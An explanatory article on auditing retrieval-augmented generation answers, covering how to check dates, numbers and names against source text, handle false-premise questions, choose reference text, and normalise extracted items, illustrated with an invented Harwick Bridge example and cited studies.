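# Auditing retrieval-augmented answers: checking dates, numbers and names against the source text, and judging answers that deny a false premise

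## What a grounding audit checks

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using a chosen collection of documents, called the corpus, instead of relying on its training alone. The corpus might be a company's manuals or a database of court decisions. The builders first split the documents into passages and index them. For each question, a search component called the retriever selects the few passages that look most relevant. These passages are the retrieved context, and the model writes its answer with them and the question in its input. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, credit the term to Lewis and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. They also explain that engineers fixed the sequence of steps in early systems, while in newer "agentic" systems the model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search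 for and how many times.

Retrieval reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised as avoiding this problem. Each tool made a false statement, or cited a source that did not support its statement, between 17% and 33% of the time. Errors can enter at any stage, including when the source text is split into passages. In an example from Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, the split cut off the sentence in which a company announced an online booking platform, and the system answered that the platform "is not specified".

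A grounding audit goes back over finished answers and checks whether what they contain comes from the corpus.

### The Harwick Bridge

Take an invented bridge, with an invented engineer, and a corpus that holds one passage about it:

> The Harwick Bridge opened on 3 May 1931. It cost £412,000, of which the county paid £150,000. Its engineer was Ada Lorne. It was closed to lorries from 1962.

Suppose a user asks, "Why was the Harwick Bridge closed in 1950?" In the invented world, nobody closed the bridge that year, so any answer that gives a reason is wrong.

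A statement about the bridge is grounded if the corpus supports it, and true if it matches the facts. A statement can therefore be grounded but false, or true but not grounded. For the next four examples only, we assume that the passage gives the wrong opening day because of a typing error, and that the bridge really opened on 8 May. We also assume that it has four arches, which the passage doesn't mention.

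| Statement in an answer | In the corpus? | In the world? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lorne was the engineer. | Yes | Yes | Grounded and true |
| The bridge opened on 3 May 1931. | Yes | No, 8 May | Grounded but false |
| The bridge has four arches. | No | Yes | True but ungrounded |
| The bridge has six arches. | No | No | Neither |

A grounding audit passes the wrong opening day because it matches the source, and flags the four arches, though correct, because the source doesn't mention them. The wrong day is a typing error in the corpus, where its owner can correct it. The number of arches came from somewhere the user cannot inspect, most likely the model's memory of its training data, which could as easily have produced a wrong number.

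True but ungrounded statements are common in practice. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) audited the answers of 18 AI agent set-ups to 230 financial requests. An auditing model first checked each claim against the agent's trace, the record of what its tools and searches had returned. It then judged whether the claim was correct, looking for outside evidence where the trace was not enough to decide. They counted a claim as hallucinated only if the trace did not support it and the evidence refuted it. Had they counted every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because they were correct. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only 0.9% of responses contained a hallucinated claim, but 14.78% of all its claims were correct and had no support in the trace. A grounding audit should flag those claims, even though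 an audit for truth would accept them.

Not everyone uses "grounded" this way. Magesh and colleagues call a legal answer grounded only if it makes a valid reference to the relevant law. By their definition, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct but "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about something else. They point out that computer scientists use the term more narrowly, to mean adherence to the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are any good. A grounding audit tests for grounding in this narrower sense.

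### Items, claims and premises

The smallest unit an audit checks is a payload item, which is one date, number or name in an answer. Audits start at this level because a model can invent a single name or figure while copying everything around it correctly, as *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Checks on whole sentences or paragraphs tend to miss such an error because the text is still coherent.

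A claim is one statement that a reader can judge on its own, and it can contain several payload items. "The Harwick Bridge cost £412,000 and opened in 1931" contains two claims. "The county paid £150,000 of the £412,000" is one claim with two numbers.

A payload item has a match if it occurs in the source text in the same or an equivalent form ("May 3rd, 1931" for "3 May 1931"). Support is a stricter test of the whole claim, because the source text has to convey everything the claim does. For example, the number in "The county paid £412,000 for the Harwick Bridge" has a match, but the claim lacks support because the source text gives £412,000 as the full cost and £150,000 as the county's share. A program can find matches quickly and with little computation. Checking support requires a reader or a judge, which in this field means a language model set to grade answers or claims.

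A false premise is an assumption in a question that is untrue or that the corpus contradicts, such as the 1950 closure. Magesh and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which LexisNexis's tool failed on such a question. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. A good answer instead contains a denial, a statement that the premise is false, such as "the bridge was not closed in 1950". It may also give a replacement fact, here the closure to lorries from 1962.

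A denial differs from an absence statement, which reports only that the sources do not contain something. The difference matters most when the corpus is out of date. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models about features added to the game Minecraft after the corpus's cut-off date. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is four). Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer, which is an absence statement. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, a denial for which it had no evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, made up a figure of eight. A grader who counts both Gemma's and Qwen's replies as refusals to answer will give credit for a false statement.

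### Why a plain search flags the wrong answer

The obvious automatic audit is a search. A program pulls every date, number and name out of the answer, looks for each in the source text, and raises a flag, a report that the item is not grounded, wherever it finds no match. Here are three answers to the question about 1950:

- "The Harwick Bridge was not closed in 1950. It was closed to lorries from 1962."
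- "The Harwick Bridge was closed in 1950 for repairs to its deck."
- "It was closed for repairs to its deck."

In the first answer, the search finds 1962 in the passage but not 1950, so it flags 1950. This answer correctly rejects the premise, and repeats the user's year only to deny it. The passage mentions a single closure, in 1962, which may or may not be enough to support the denial, but the absence of 1950 doesn't settle that question. The second answer accepts the false premise and is also flagged for 1950. The third accepts it too, but is not flagged because it contains no date, number or name.

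Checkers far more elaborate than a text search also make the first of these mistakes. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector to find hallucinated statements in scientific peer reviews and ran it on 13,803 human-written reviews for a 2024 machine-learning conference. In a manual check of 200 flags, some false alarms came from reviewers quoting a paper's exaggerated claims, which the detector treated as the reviewers' own.

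One remedy is to exclude such sentences from the check. *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating tests of AI judges, includes grounding instructions for the judge not to extract negative claims unless the reference text directly contradicts them, and to skip statements that merely assess another statement. This would prevent the false flag on the first answer, but it would also leave most unsupported denials, like the one about copper horse armor, unchecked.

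### Measuring the checker

Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the audit flags. On the three answers above, the search raised two flags and one was correct, so its precision is one half. It caught one of the two bad answers, so its recall is also one half.

Some checkers output a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these checkers is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound claim. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the checker ranks every error above every sound claim.

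Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had two AI verifiers judge the same medical claims. The verifiers agreed 74.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.505, which implies that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. The auditing model in *AgenticFinBench* agreed more closely with human experts on whether the trace supported a claim, with 92.33% agreement and a kappa of 0.81. These checks matter because only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims in the medical study were real errors.

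### Questions the corpus cannot answer

An audit can catch ungrounded answers without tracing any details by asking questions whose answers are missing from the corpus. If a system answers one, it must have got the answer from somewhere else. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, call such questions canaries, and found theirs by accident. They had collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded the same documents into three commercial systems. A check then showed that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer they were meant to provide. The team left the gaps in place and, in August 2026, put every question to every system three times, which gave 54 unanswerable trials per system.

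| System | Accuracy when it answered (all questions) | Unanswerable trials it answered | Of those, factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

The three models are within a point of each other on accuracy. They differ in what they do when the corpus doesn't contain the answer, but an accuracy score barely reflects that difference, because 45 of the 74 answers to the unanswerable trials happened to be right. The questions concerned public facts, some of which the models had evidently learned in training. Training would help much less on a private corpus, and the authors expect the habit of answering anyway to produce fabrications there, though they did not test it.

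All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. They disclose this and have released their logs so that others can recompute the figures. The three systems did not get the same prompt. OpenAI's and Google's received an instruction to stay within the documents, with wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such an instruction, so the vendor's own product was not told to decline. This is evidence against the suspicion that the prompts favoured it, and it makes Gemini's 53 answers out of 54 more striking, since Gemini had the instruction. It also means that the table compares products under somewhat different conditions. CustomGPT.ai's apparent lead over OpenAI is too small to mean anything, because it comes down to three questions against four, out of 18. The gap between Gemini and the other two is far too wide to dismiss for the same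 reason.

The team also nearly made a much worse error. Before grading, a small language model classified each response as an attempt or a refusal. During a trial run on 107 hard questions, the team discovered that this classifier was failing silently and that the fallback rule would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. This would have penalized the systems that behaved best on the 18 canaries, with no visible sign of a problem in the results.

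### The order of work

Masimov and colleagues split each answer into claims, retrieved evidence for each claim, had a model judge it, and then went through all 606 of the resulting flags by hand. An audit that also has to deal with dates, names and false premises needs a few more steps:

1. Fix the source text. Decide whether to check answers against the whole corpus or only the retrieved context, and save a copy of it as it stood when the system answered.
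2. List the payload items in each answer and look for a match for each one. On the first Harwick answer this finds 1962 and fails to find 1950.
3. Split the answer into claims and check each for support, including those whose items all matched. This is where "the county paid £412,000" fails.
4. Compare the answer with the question. If the question has a false premise, record whether the answer accepted it, denied it or only reported that the sources do not mention it. The flag on 1950 comes off here.
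5. Check the denial itself, and any replacement fact, against the source text.
6. Have people review a sample of the flags, to estimate precision, and a sample of what the audit passed, to estimate recall.
7. Use both estimates to turn the raw count of flags into an error rate for the system, and only then decide what to fix.

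## Choosing the text to check against

The auditor first decides whether answers have to agree with the passages they cite, everything in the retrieved context, or the whole corpus. Each of these normally contains the one before it, so a claim can fail against a narrower text and pass against a wider one.

Suppose that the Harwick system has split its passage in two. The first half gives the opening date and the costs, and the second half gives the engineer and the closure to lorries. For one question, the retriever fetches the first half and an irrelevant passage about the county's road budget. The answer makes four claims, each with a citation:

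| Claim | Passage it cites | In the cited passage? | In the context? | In the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 3 May 1931. | First half | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It cost £412,000. | Road budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ada Lorne was the engineer. | First half | No | No | Yes |
| It has four arches. | First half | No | No | No |

The cost is right but has the wrong citation, an error that only a check of the cited passages reveals. The model never received the half of the passage that names the engineer, Ada Lorne, so the name must have come from training or a guess. A context check flags the name, but a corpus check passes it.

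### Context check or corpus check

A corpus check shows whether the corpus supports a claim, while a context check shows whether the model had the evidence in its input when it wrote the claim. The context check matters for remembered facts because the model's memory doesn't change when the corpus does. If the corpus owner corrects an engineer's name, a system that answers from memory will keep giving the old one.

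*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that retrieval systems often answer from what the model learned in training instead of the retrieved passage, and it introduces a dataset of 99,094 cases to detect this. Ju, Wang and Zhang took passages from two existing question sets, found the name that answered each question, and swapped it for another name of the same type. A model that still gives the original name has not followed the passage. Without the swap, an ordinary context check can miss this problem, because a fact the model learned in training may also appear in the passage.

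Answers from a model's memory can score higher on common quality measures. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a Georgia Tech team's report on answering scientific questions, found that leading models run without extra controls generally scored better on similarity to reference answers. Based on its diagnostics, the team attributed this advantage to the models' memory rather than to the retrieved text.

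A context check also doesn't test whether the retriever chose the right documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on a company's internal documents, includes questions for which the corpus contains both a current and a superseded document. If the retriever returns only the superseded one, the system will report outdated information as fact, and a context check will find support for it.

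A corpus check can catch that error, but it is harder to carry out. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had people judge 560 claims that a system generated from 1,479 news articles. Each claim belonged to a news story with 9 or 10 linked articles. Those articles were enough to judge 87% of the claims, but the other 13% required further articles, so an auditor who checked only the linked ones might have wrongly flagged some claims.

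Giving a model the entire corpus did not work well either. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all the articles in its input, had a balanced accuracy of 57.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached 74.0% when it received only the 15 passages most similar to each claim. The comparison is rough because these are different models, and both are now old.

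It makes sense to check each claim against the retrieved context first, then search the corpus for the claims that fail. Claims supported only by the corpus search are grounded, but the auditor should count them separately because they suggest that the retriever missed something or that the model answered before retrieval finished.

### What a citation shows

Readers who want to verify an answer will usually open the passage it cites, so an audit of a system with citations should check answers against those passages too. But a cited passage that supports a claim does not prove that the model used it.

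Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a model that answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. They copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

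With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web text. Three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. This goes further than their experiment supports, because it measures how often a model cites a passage because of a planted phrase, and few real passages contain such phrases. The experiment does show that a model's choice of citation can depend on matching words. An auditor can therefore use citations to test whether readers will find the evidence, but not to work out where a claim came from.

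### Raw text and derived text

Many systems also store summaries of their documents, lists of extracted facts or transcripts of tables. Checking an answer against these shorter texts can miss errors, because an answer based on a faulty summary will agree with that summary. Suppose the Harwick system first summarizes its passage as "the county paid £412,000 for the bridge" and then repeats this to the user. The mistake can be found only by checking the original passage, which gives the county's share as £150,000.

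Metropolitansky and Larson call a processing step generative if it can change the text or add to it, as summarizing does, and non-generative if it only copies, as selecting passages does. They treat only the source documents as ground truth, because every generative step can introduce an error. The intermediate texts still help to find the step that introduced an error.

A checker can also invent evidence. To prevent this, the checking method VeriTrail uses a program to give every sentence an identifier, and the judge returns the identifiers of the sentences that bear on the claim. The program discards any identifier that does not exist and looks up the rest, so every quoted sentence is real.

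Lists of extracted facts have gaps as well as errors. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, had a model list facts from five documents and then checked the list for 40 particular facts. The list contained 34 of them, including only five of the nine about history. An audit against that list would flag an answer for correctly stating any of the six missing facts.

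*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system whose answers were first checked against a derived reference text and later against a raw one. The system answers questions about research papers by finding the right papers in a pool of 27,487, citing a page and a table or figure, and writing an answer. During this process, a vision model transcribes the cited tables and figures. The earlier check compared the answers with these transcripts, so it could detect only inconsistencies within the pipeline. If the vision model misread a number and the answer repeated it, the answer still matched the transcript.

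The new check gave a judge the question, the answer and the raw text of the cited pages, with an instruction to reject even true statements that the pages did not contain. It found support for 39 of 67 answer components, or 58%. Support did not predict correctness:

| Type of answer | Correct when supported | Correct when unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
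| Free-form | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

One possible reason is that the model learned the papers' results in training, since they date from 2024 and 2025. Another is that the judge did not see everything on the page. Chauhan notes that text extracted from PDFs often lacks equations entirely, so some "unsupported" answers may have had evidence that the extraction lost.

The samples are also small. The 67 components come from 55 development questions, and the separate test set has only 71. Only 16 multiple-choice answers were unsupported, so one answer shifts the rate by six percentage points, and a moderate link between support and correctness could easily go undetected. The same model also wrote and judged the answers. Still, the result is a reason not to use a grounding check to filter for correctness. If the system had withheld every unsupported multiple-choice answer, its accuracy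 would have fallen from 90.2% to 53.7%, because the scoring counts a blank as wrong.

### Errors in the source text

The "raw" text of a PDF or a scan is the output of a parser, a program that converts the page to plain text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested how well 58 models parse 1,475 pages, each in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and photographed or re-shared. The best model averaged 79.69 out of 100 across the three versions. On average, models scored 11.61 points lower on the photographed or re-shared pages than on the clean ones.

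That score combines text, tables and formulas, so it does not mean that a fifth of the facts are wrong. The individual errors are more useful to an auditor. One model changed the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370, but copied the same amount in words correctly. Another changed revenue growth of +11% to 112%. An auditor who checks answers against such text would mark the correct figure as an error and accept the wrong one.

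A high overall parsing score offers little protection against wrong numbers. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParseBench-2* that one wrong digit barely changes a similarity score on a long page. In their example, the parser Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a whole table of percentages, yet an older metric gave its output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as a rival parser that had made no such error. The rival belongs to LlamaIndex, where the authors work, and leads their ranking, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but much less so about the example.

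Sometimes the parser copies every character correctly and still changes the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract in which someone had struck out a 90-day deadline and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The parser dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". An answer that gives the deadline as 90 days would match the parsed text, although that term is void. On documents where formatting carries meaning, parsing accuracy averaged 82.9%, but answers based on the parsed text were only about 53% accurate.

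Tables lose meaning when the parser flattens them into lines of text. A county table might have the columns "County's share" and "Total cost" and continue onto a second page. If the parser does not carry the headings over, the entry for our bridge becomes "Harwick 150,000 412,000". A checker can still match both numbers but can't tell from the text which is the share and which is the total. Sun and colleagues found that tables that cross pages were among the harder cases, with an average parsing accuracy of 40.7%.

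### Old versions and contradictions

Documents in a corpus can disagree even when they are parsed correctly. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a vitamin D question for which the retriever returns both a 2010 guideline recommending 400 IU (international units) and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800 IU, so the context supports either answer. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) raises the same concern about outdated and contradictory research abstracts in healthcare. Mismatched guideline versions also complicated the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues.

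To study contradictions, González and Díaz had a language model generate five documents on different subjects, made a copy of each with some of the facts changed, and loaded all ten into a retrieval system. The original history document correctly dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, and the altered copy gave 28 January. When they asked for the date, the system retrieved text containing both dates. It answered 21 January, so comparing its answer with the reference answer showed no error.

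Their judge, which compared the answer with the retrieved text, gave it 0.41 out of 1 for consistency and identified the contradictory date. It did the same for correct answers about the speed of light, the height of Aconcagua and the length of statin treatment. The low score does not mean that the answer is wrong, but the auditor can tell from it that the evidence is in dispute. A plain text search would have accepted either 21 January or 28 January.

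The retriever's relevance scores did not reveal this, because a passage with the wrong date is just as relevant to the question as one with the right date. Of the four collections in the study, the one made of originals and altered copies had the highest average relevance score and the lowest average consistency score.

González and Díaz store each extracted fact with its source document and look for places where two documents give different values for the same property, so that they can find conflicts before anyone asks a question. This is a reasonable use of extracted facts, because a person can check each one against its source. It also produces false alarms, because some properties have several correct values, such as the closing date of a bridge that has closed twice. The study is small, with 25 questions, one run of each and one human evaluator, and the planted errors may be easier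 to find than the disagreements in a real archive.

### Preparing the reference text

The auditor should first save a dated copy of the corpus as it stood when the system answered, along with the retrieved context for each question. The context needs its own record because a later search may return different passages if the index has changed. The auditor should then compute a hash of every file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different string, so anyone can confirm later that the copy is intact.

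Chauhan describes what can happen without a fixed copy. After an earlier stage of the pipeline changed, a measurement script silently began analysing 90 cases instead of 97 and returned a slightly different result. Chauhan then tied the script to the saved output it had originally used.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that uses a versioned copy of the corpus to test whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of the decision. If the information needed for the test is missing, the library reports "unknown" instead of a failure.

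Every passage should have an identifier for its document and version, and its position in that document. A page number alone is not enough, because it may apply to only one edition. The page numbers that Chauhan's system gave for tables and figures matched the reference annotations 72% of the time when it worked from official copies of papers, but only about 41% with preprints.

Reviewers need to check the parsed text by hand against the original pages. Sun and colleagues checked their own hand-corrected transcripts in a way that would also work here. Senior reviewers examined a random sample of around 10% of the documents, spread across document types, and the whole batch went back for another review if accuracy fell below 98%. For a grounding audit, the reviewers should concentrate on numbers, names, negations, crossed-out text and table headings. If they check 149 randomly chosen details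 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%, because a 2% error rate would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049).

Finally, before reading any answers, the auditor needs a written rule for which source to trust when sources conflict. Otherwise it is too easy to favour whichever document agrees with the answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that addresses conflicts even earlier, by comparing each new passage with similar ones already in the collection and asking the user to resolve any contradiction.

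The auditor should usually check an answer against the newest document, unless the question is about an earlier period. For example, the auditor should use the 2020 guideline if the user asks how much vitamin D to take now, but the 2010 guideline if the user asks what doctors recommended in 2010. If two documents have equal standing and neither replaces the other, the auditor should record the conflict and accept an answer that reports both versions.

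## Finding and matching the dates, numbers and names

Once the reference text is fixed, a program can make the first pass over the answers. It extracts the dates, numbers and names from each answer, converts them to a standard form and looks for them in the reference text, which it must convert in the same way. For example, "3 May 1931" and "May 3rd, 1931" match only after both are converted to 1931-05-03.

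```
for each passage in the reference text:
    for each item in extract(passage):
        store its type, standard form, passage and position

for each item in extract(answer):
    look up stored items of the same type with an equivalent form
    if there are any:  record every location and the rule that matched
    otherwise:         record "not found"
```

Recording the location of each match lets a reviewer go straight to the evidence. If the record also includes the rule used to accept the match (identical, rounded, alias and so on), the auditor can find and withdraw every match that depended on a rule that later proves too generous.

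Suppose that the Harwick system gives this answer:

> The Harwick Bridge opened on May 3rd, 1931. Its engineer was A. Lorne. It cost about £410,000. The county paid £150,000 and others paid the remaining £262,000. It has six arches, and its ban on lorries dates from 1926.

A simple version of the program, which recognises numbers only when they contain digits, produces this record:

| Item in the answer | Standard form | In the passage | Outcome |
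|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick Bridge | harwick bridge | Sentence 1 | Match |
| May 3rd, 1931 | 1931-05-03 | Sentence 1 | Match |
| A. Lorne | surname lorne, initial a | Sentence 3, "Ada Lorne" | Match by initial |
| about £410,000 | 410,000 pounds, rounded | Sentence 2, "£412,000" | Match by rounding |
| £150,000 | 150,000 pounds | Sentence 2 | Match |
| £262,000 | 262,000 pounds | Not found | False alarm |
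| six | Not extracted | Never searched | Miss |
| 1926 | year 1926 | Not found | Correct flag |

The program correctly flagged 1926, because the passage gives 1962. Its flag on £262,000 was a false alarm, because that figure isn't in the passage but can be calculated by subtracting the county's £150,000 from £412,000. The program missed the six arches, which the passage doesn't mention, because it didn't check numbers written as words.

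### A test of exact matching

The strictest matcher skips the standard form and accepts a number only if the identical string of characters occurs in the evidence. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chose the best cards for a household's spending, and a language model explained the choice. The model had to return each claim with a list of the evidence records, names and numbers it had used. A checker then put the claim through four gates:

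1. Every evidence record on the list exists.
2. Every name on the list is a permitted name.
3. Every number on the list is identical to a permitted string.
4. The evidence is of the right type, so that a claim that one card beats another cites a comparison.

Before any repair, the number gate found 388 errors from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 182 from Llama 3.3 70B and none from Claude Sonnet 4.6 across 150 cases in which the model had the full evidence. After the models had one chance to correct their claims, the gate rejected 97 claims from GPT-4o-mini, 84 from Llama and one from Sonnet.

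These counts include numbers that differ from the evidence only in format, so they don't show how often the models got an amount wrong. The prompt listed the permitted strings and prohibited rounding or reformatting them, so the gate partly tested whether a model follows formatting instructions.

Gupta also had three people judge 25 of the claims, 15 of which the checker had rejected at one of the first three gates. All three people accepted four of those 15. The disagreement was mainly over trailing zeros, because the checker had treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. A matcher that converts both strings to the value 2,400 doesn't make this mistake.

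The sample also contained one clear error in the other direction, where the checker accepted a claim it should have rejected. The claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but the model had left its lists empty and the checker looked only at the lists. An invented figure could be missed in the same way. An audit should therefore extract the dates, numbers and names from the answer's own wording and never rely on the system to list them.

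The checker also permits the numbers 0 to 3 everywhere. It caught an invented "4% cashback", but an invented 3% would have passed the number check.

### Extracting the items

Dates and numbers follow regular patterns, so a program can find them with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe sequences of characters. Names have no such pattern, so the program needs a name recogniser, a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

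*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices and checks each draft against the case file. The system sorts the items by type and keeps several written variants of each, so it accepts 03.11.2024 in a report when the file has 2024-11-03. In tests with planted errors, its pattern checks detected 83% of the wrong values and 90% of the missing ones.

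Comparing two dates is easy once a program has read both correctly, so many of the undetected errors probably involved items that no pattern covered. The paper says that its results depend on how well the patterns cover the field. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice assistants, also found that reading the values was the main difficulty. A program and a language model each made the same 744 checks. Where they disagreed, reviewers sided with the program eight times and with the model seven times, and all of the program's errors came from parsing speech.

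A small error in a search pattern can make a program miss a whole class of items. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) includes patterns for dates such as 1931-05-03 that require a non-digit character on both sides, so they would miss a date at the start or end of a text. A pattern that only forbids a digit in those positions would find it. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, used a pattern that recognised only unaccented letters, so a name beginning with Š or Ł could not match. The auditor can find such errors by marking the items in a few dozen answers by hand and comparing them with the program's list.

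The program should also remove typographical differences before it compares text. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks quotations from clinical guidelines, converts text to lower case and to one Unicode form (Unicode can encode the same accented letter in two ways). It also replaces curly quotation marks and the various dashes with plain ones and collapses repeated spaces into one. The program should look for ranges before single numbers, because otherwise it may read the dash in "5–10" as a minus sign and store negative ten.

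Some items appear in the source only in paraphrase, as when the source has "a dozen years" and the answer has 12. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked that the documents they generated contained particular facts by first running a pattern search on the cleaned text, then using a language model only for paraphrased mentions. A grounding audit can use the same order, as long as the model has to identify the passage.

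### Dates

The standard form for a date is year, month and day, with a question mark for any unknown part. The date of the lorry closure in the Harwick passage becomes 1962-?-?.

A date such as 3/5/1931 means 3 May in Britain and 5 March in the United States. Dates in this format are ambiguous when the first two numbers differ and both are 12 or less, which is true of 132 days a year. Other dates in the document often show which order it uses. For example, 25/12/1931 must put the day first. If nothing in the document settles the order, the program should keep both readings and mark any match as ambiguous.

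A date in an answer may be less precise than the date in its source, but not more precise. "May 1931" matches 3 May 1931, but "1 January 1962" does not match a source that gives only the year. A date parser can hide this error by filling in the missing parts. *PRIMETIME* (2025) reports that the chrono-node library inserts the current year when it can't confidently read one. The paper tested six libraries, including chrono-node, on dates in unusual formats, and the best read only 36% correctly. Unfamiliar separators such as a vertical bar caused failures, as did the ordinal endings in "22nd" and "3rd".

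Most documents use more conventional formats than that, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary failure rates. The matcher should still strip the "rd" from "May 3rd" before parsing. If it cannot parse a date, it should record the date as "unread", because "not found" would count the parser's failure against the answer.

Relative dates need an anchor, the date from which to count. If an answer puts the lorry closure "thirty-one years after the opening", the anchor is 1931 and the result is 1962, which matches. "Last year" in a document from 2019 means 2018, even if the system repeats the phrase in 2026, so the program needs both the document's date and the answer's date.

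*Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) calculates dates with fixed rules, not a language model. Its models only find phrases such as "within five weeks" and link each one to an instruction. The rules then count from the date of the visit. A wrong date can therefore come only from a wrong link or a wrong conversion, and a reviewer can inspect both.

Fixed rules struggle with dates that depend on several steps or on other events, such as "the first Monday after the bridge opened" (4 May 1931). Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) note this weakness in traditional systems in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*. They have a language model translate the phrase into a short program that calculates the date. An auditor can read the program, so this method keeps most of the advantage of fixed rules.

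A range needs a start and an end, either of which may be open, as in "from 1962". If the source says that the Harwick Bridge was closed to lorries "from 1962" and an answer says that it was closed to them in 1970, a search for 1970 finds nothing, although that year lies inside the range. The program should record the year as "within a range" and leave the decision to the check of the whole claim. The matcher also has to expand shortened forms, so that "1931–35" ends in 1935 and "the 1930s" runs from 1930 to 1939.

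### Numbers and their units

The same amount can appear as 412,000, 412 000 or, in German, 412.000. An English reader would take the German form to mean 412, so the program has to determine which convention a document uses before it removes the separators.

Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured how much normalisation matters in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The converted text contains 14,269 numbers with grouped digits, and a literal search for 48964.89 fails to find 48,964.89. Normalisation changed the results of only two of the twelve realistic searches they tried, the one for a number typed without its comma and one for a phrase that the converter had split across table cells. It made no measurable difference to how many of their 51 questions an AI agent answered correctly, possibly because an agent can retry a search in another form,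 which a matching program that searches only once cannot do.

Typesetting causes similar trouble. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a checker for the numbers in research papers that AI agents write. In one set of experiments, 35 new numbers failed the check, 12 of them because the checker misread typesetting code, such as a comma inside braces or a minus sign set apart from its number. Financial accounts often put negative numbers in brackets instead of using a minus sign.

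The standard form has to include the unit. In the Gujarat report, some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees). The heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143 lines. Rs. 10,597.61 lakh and Rs. 105.98 crore are the same amount, apart from rounding, but a program that ignores units will treat them as different numbers. If the program can't find a number's unit, it should store the unit as unknown, because a wrong guess could make the amount 100 times too large or too small.

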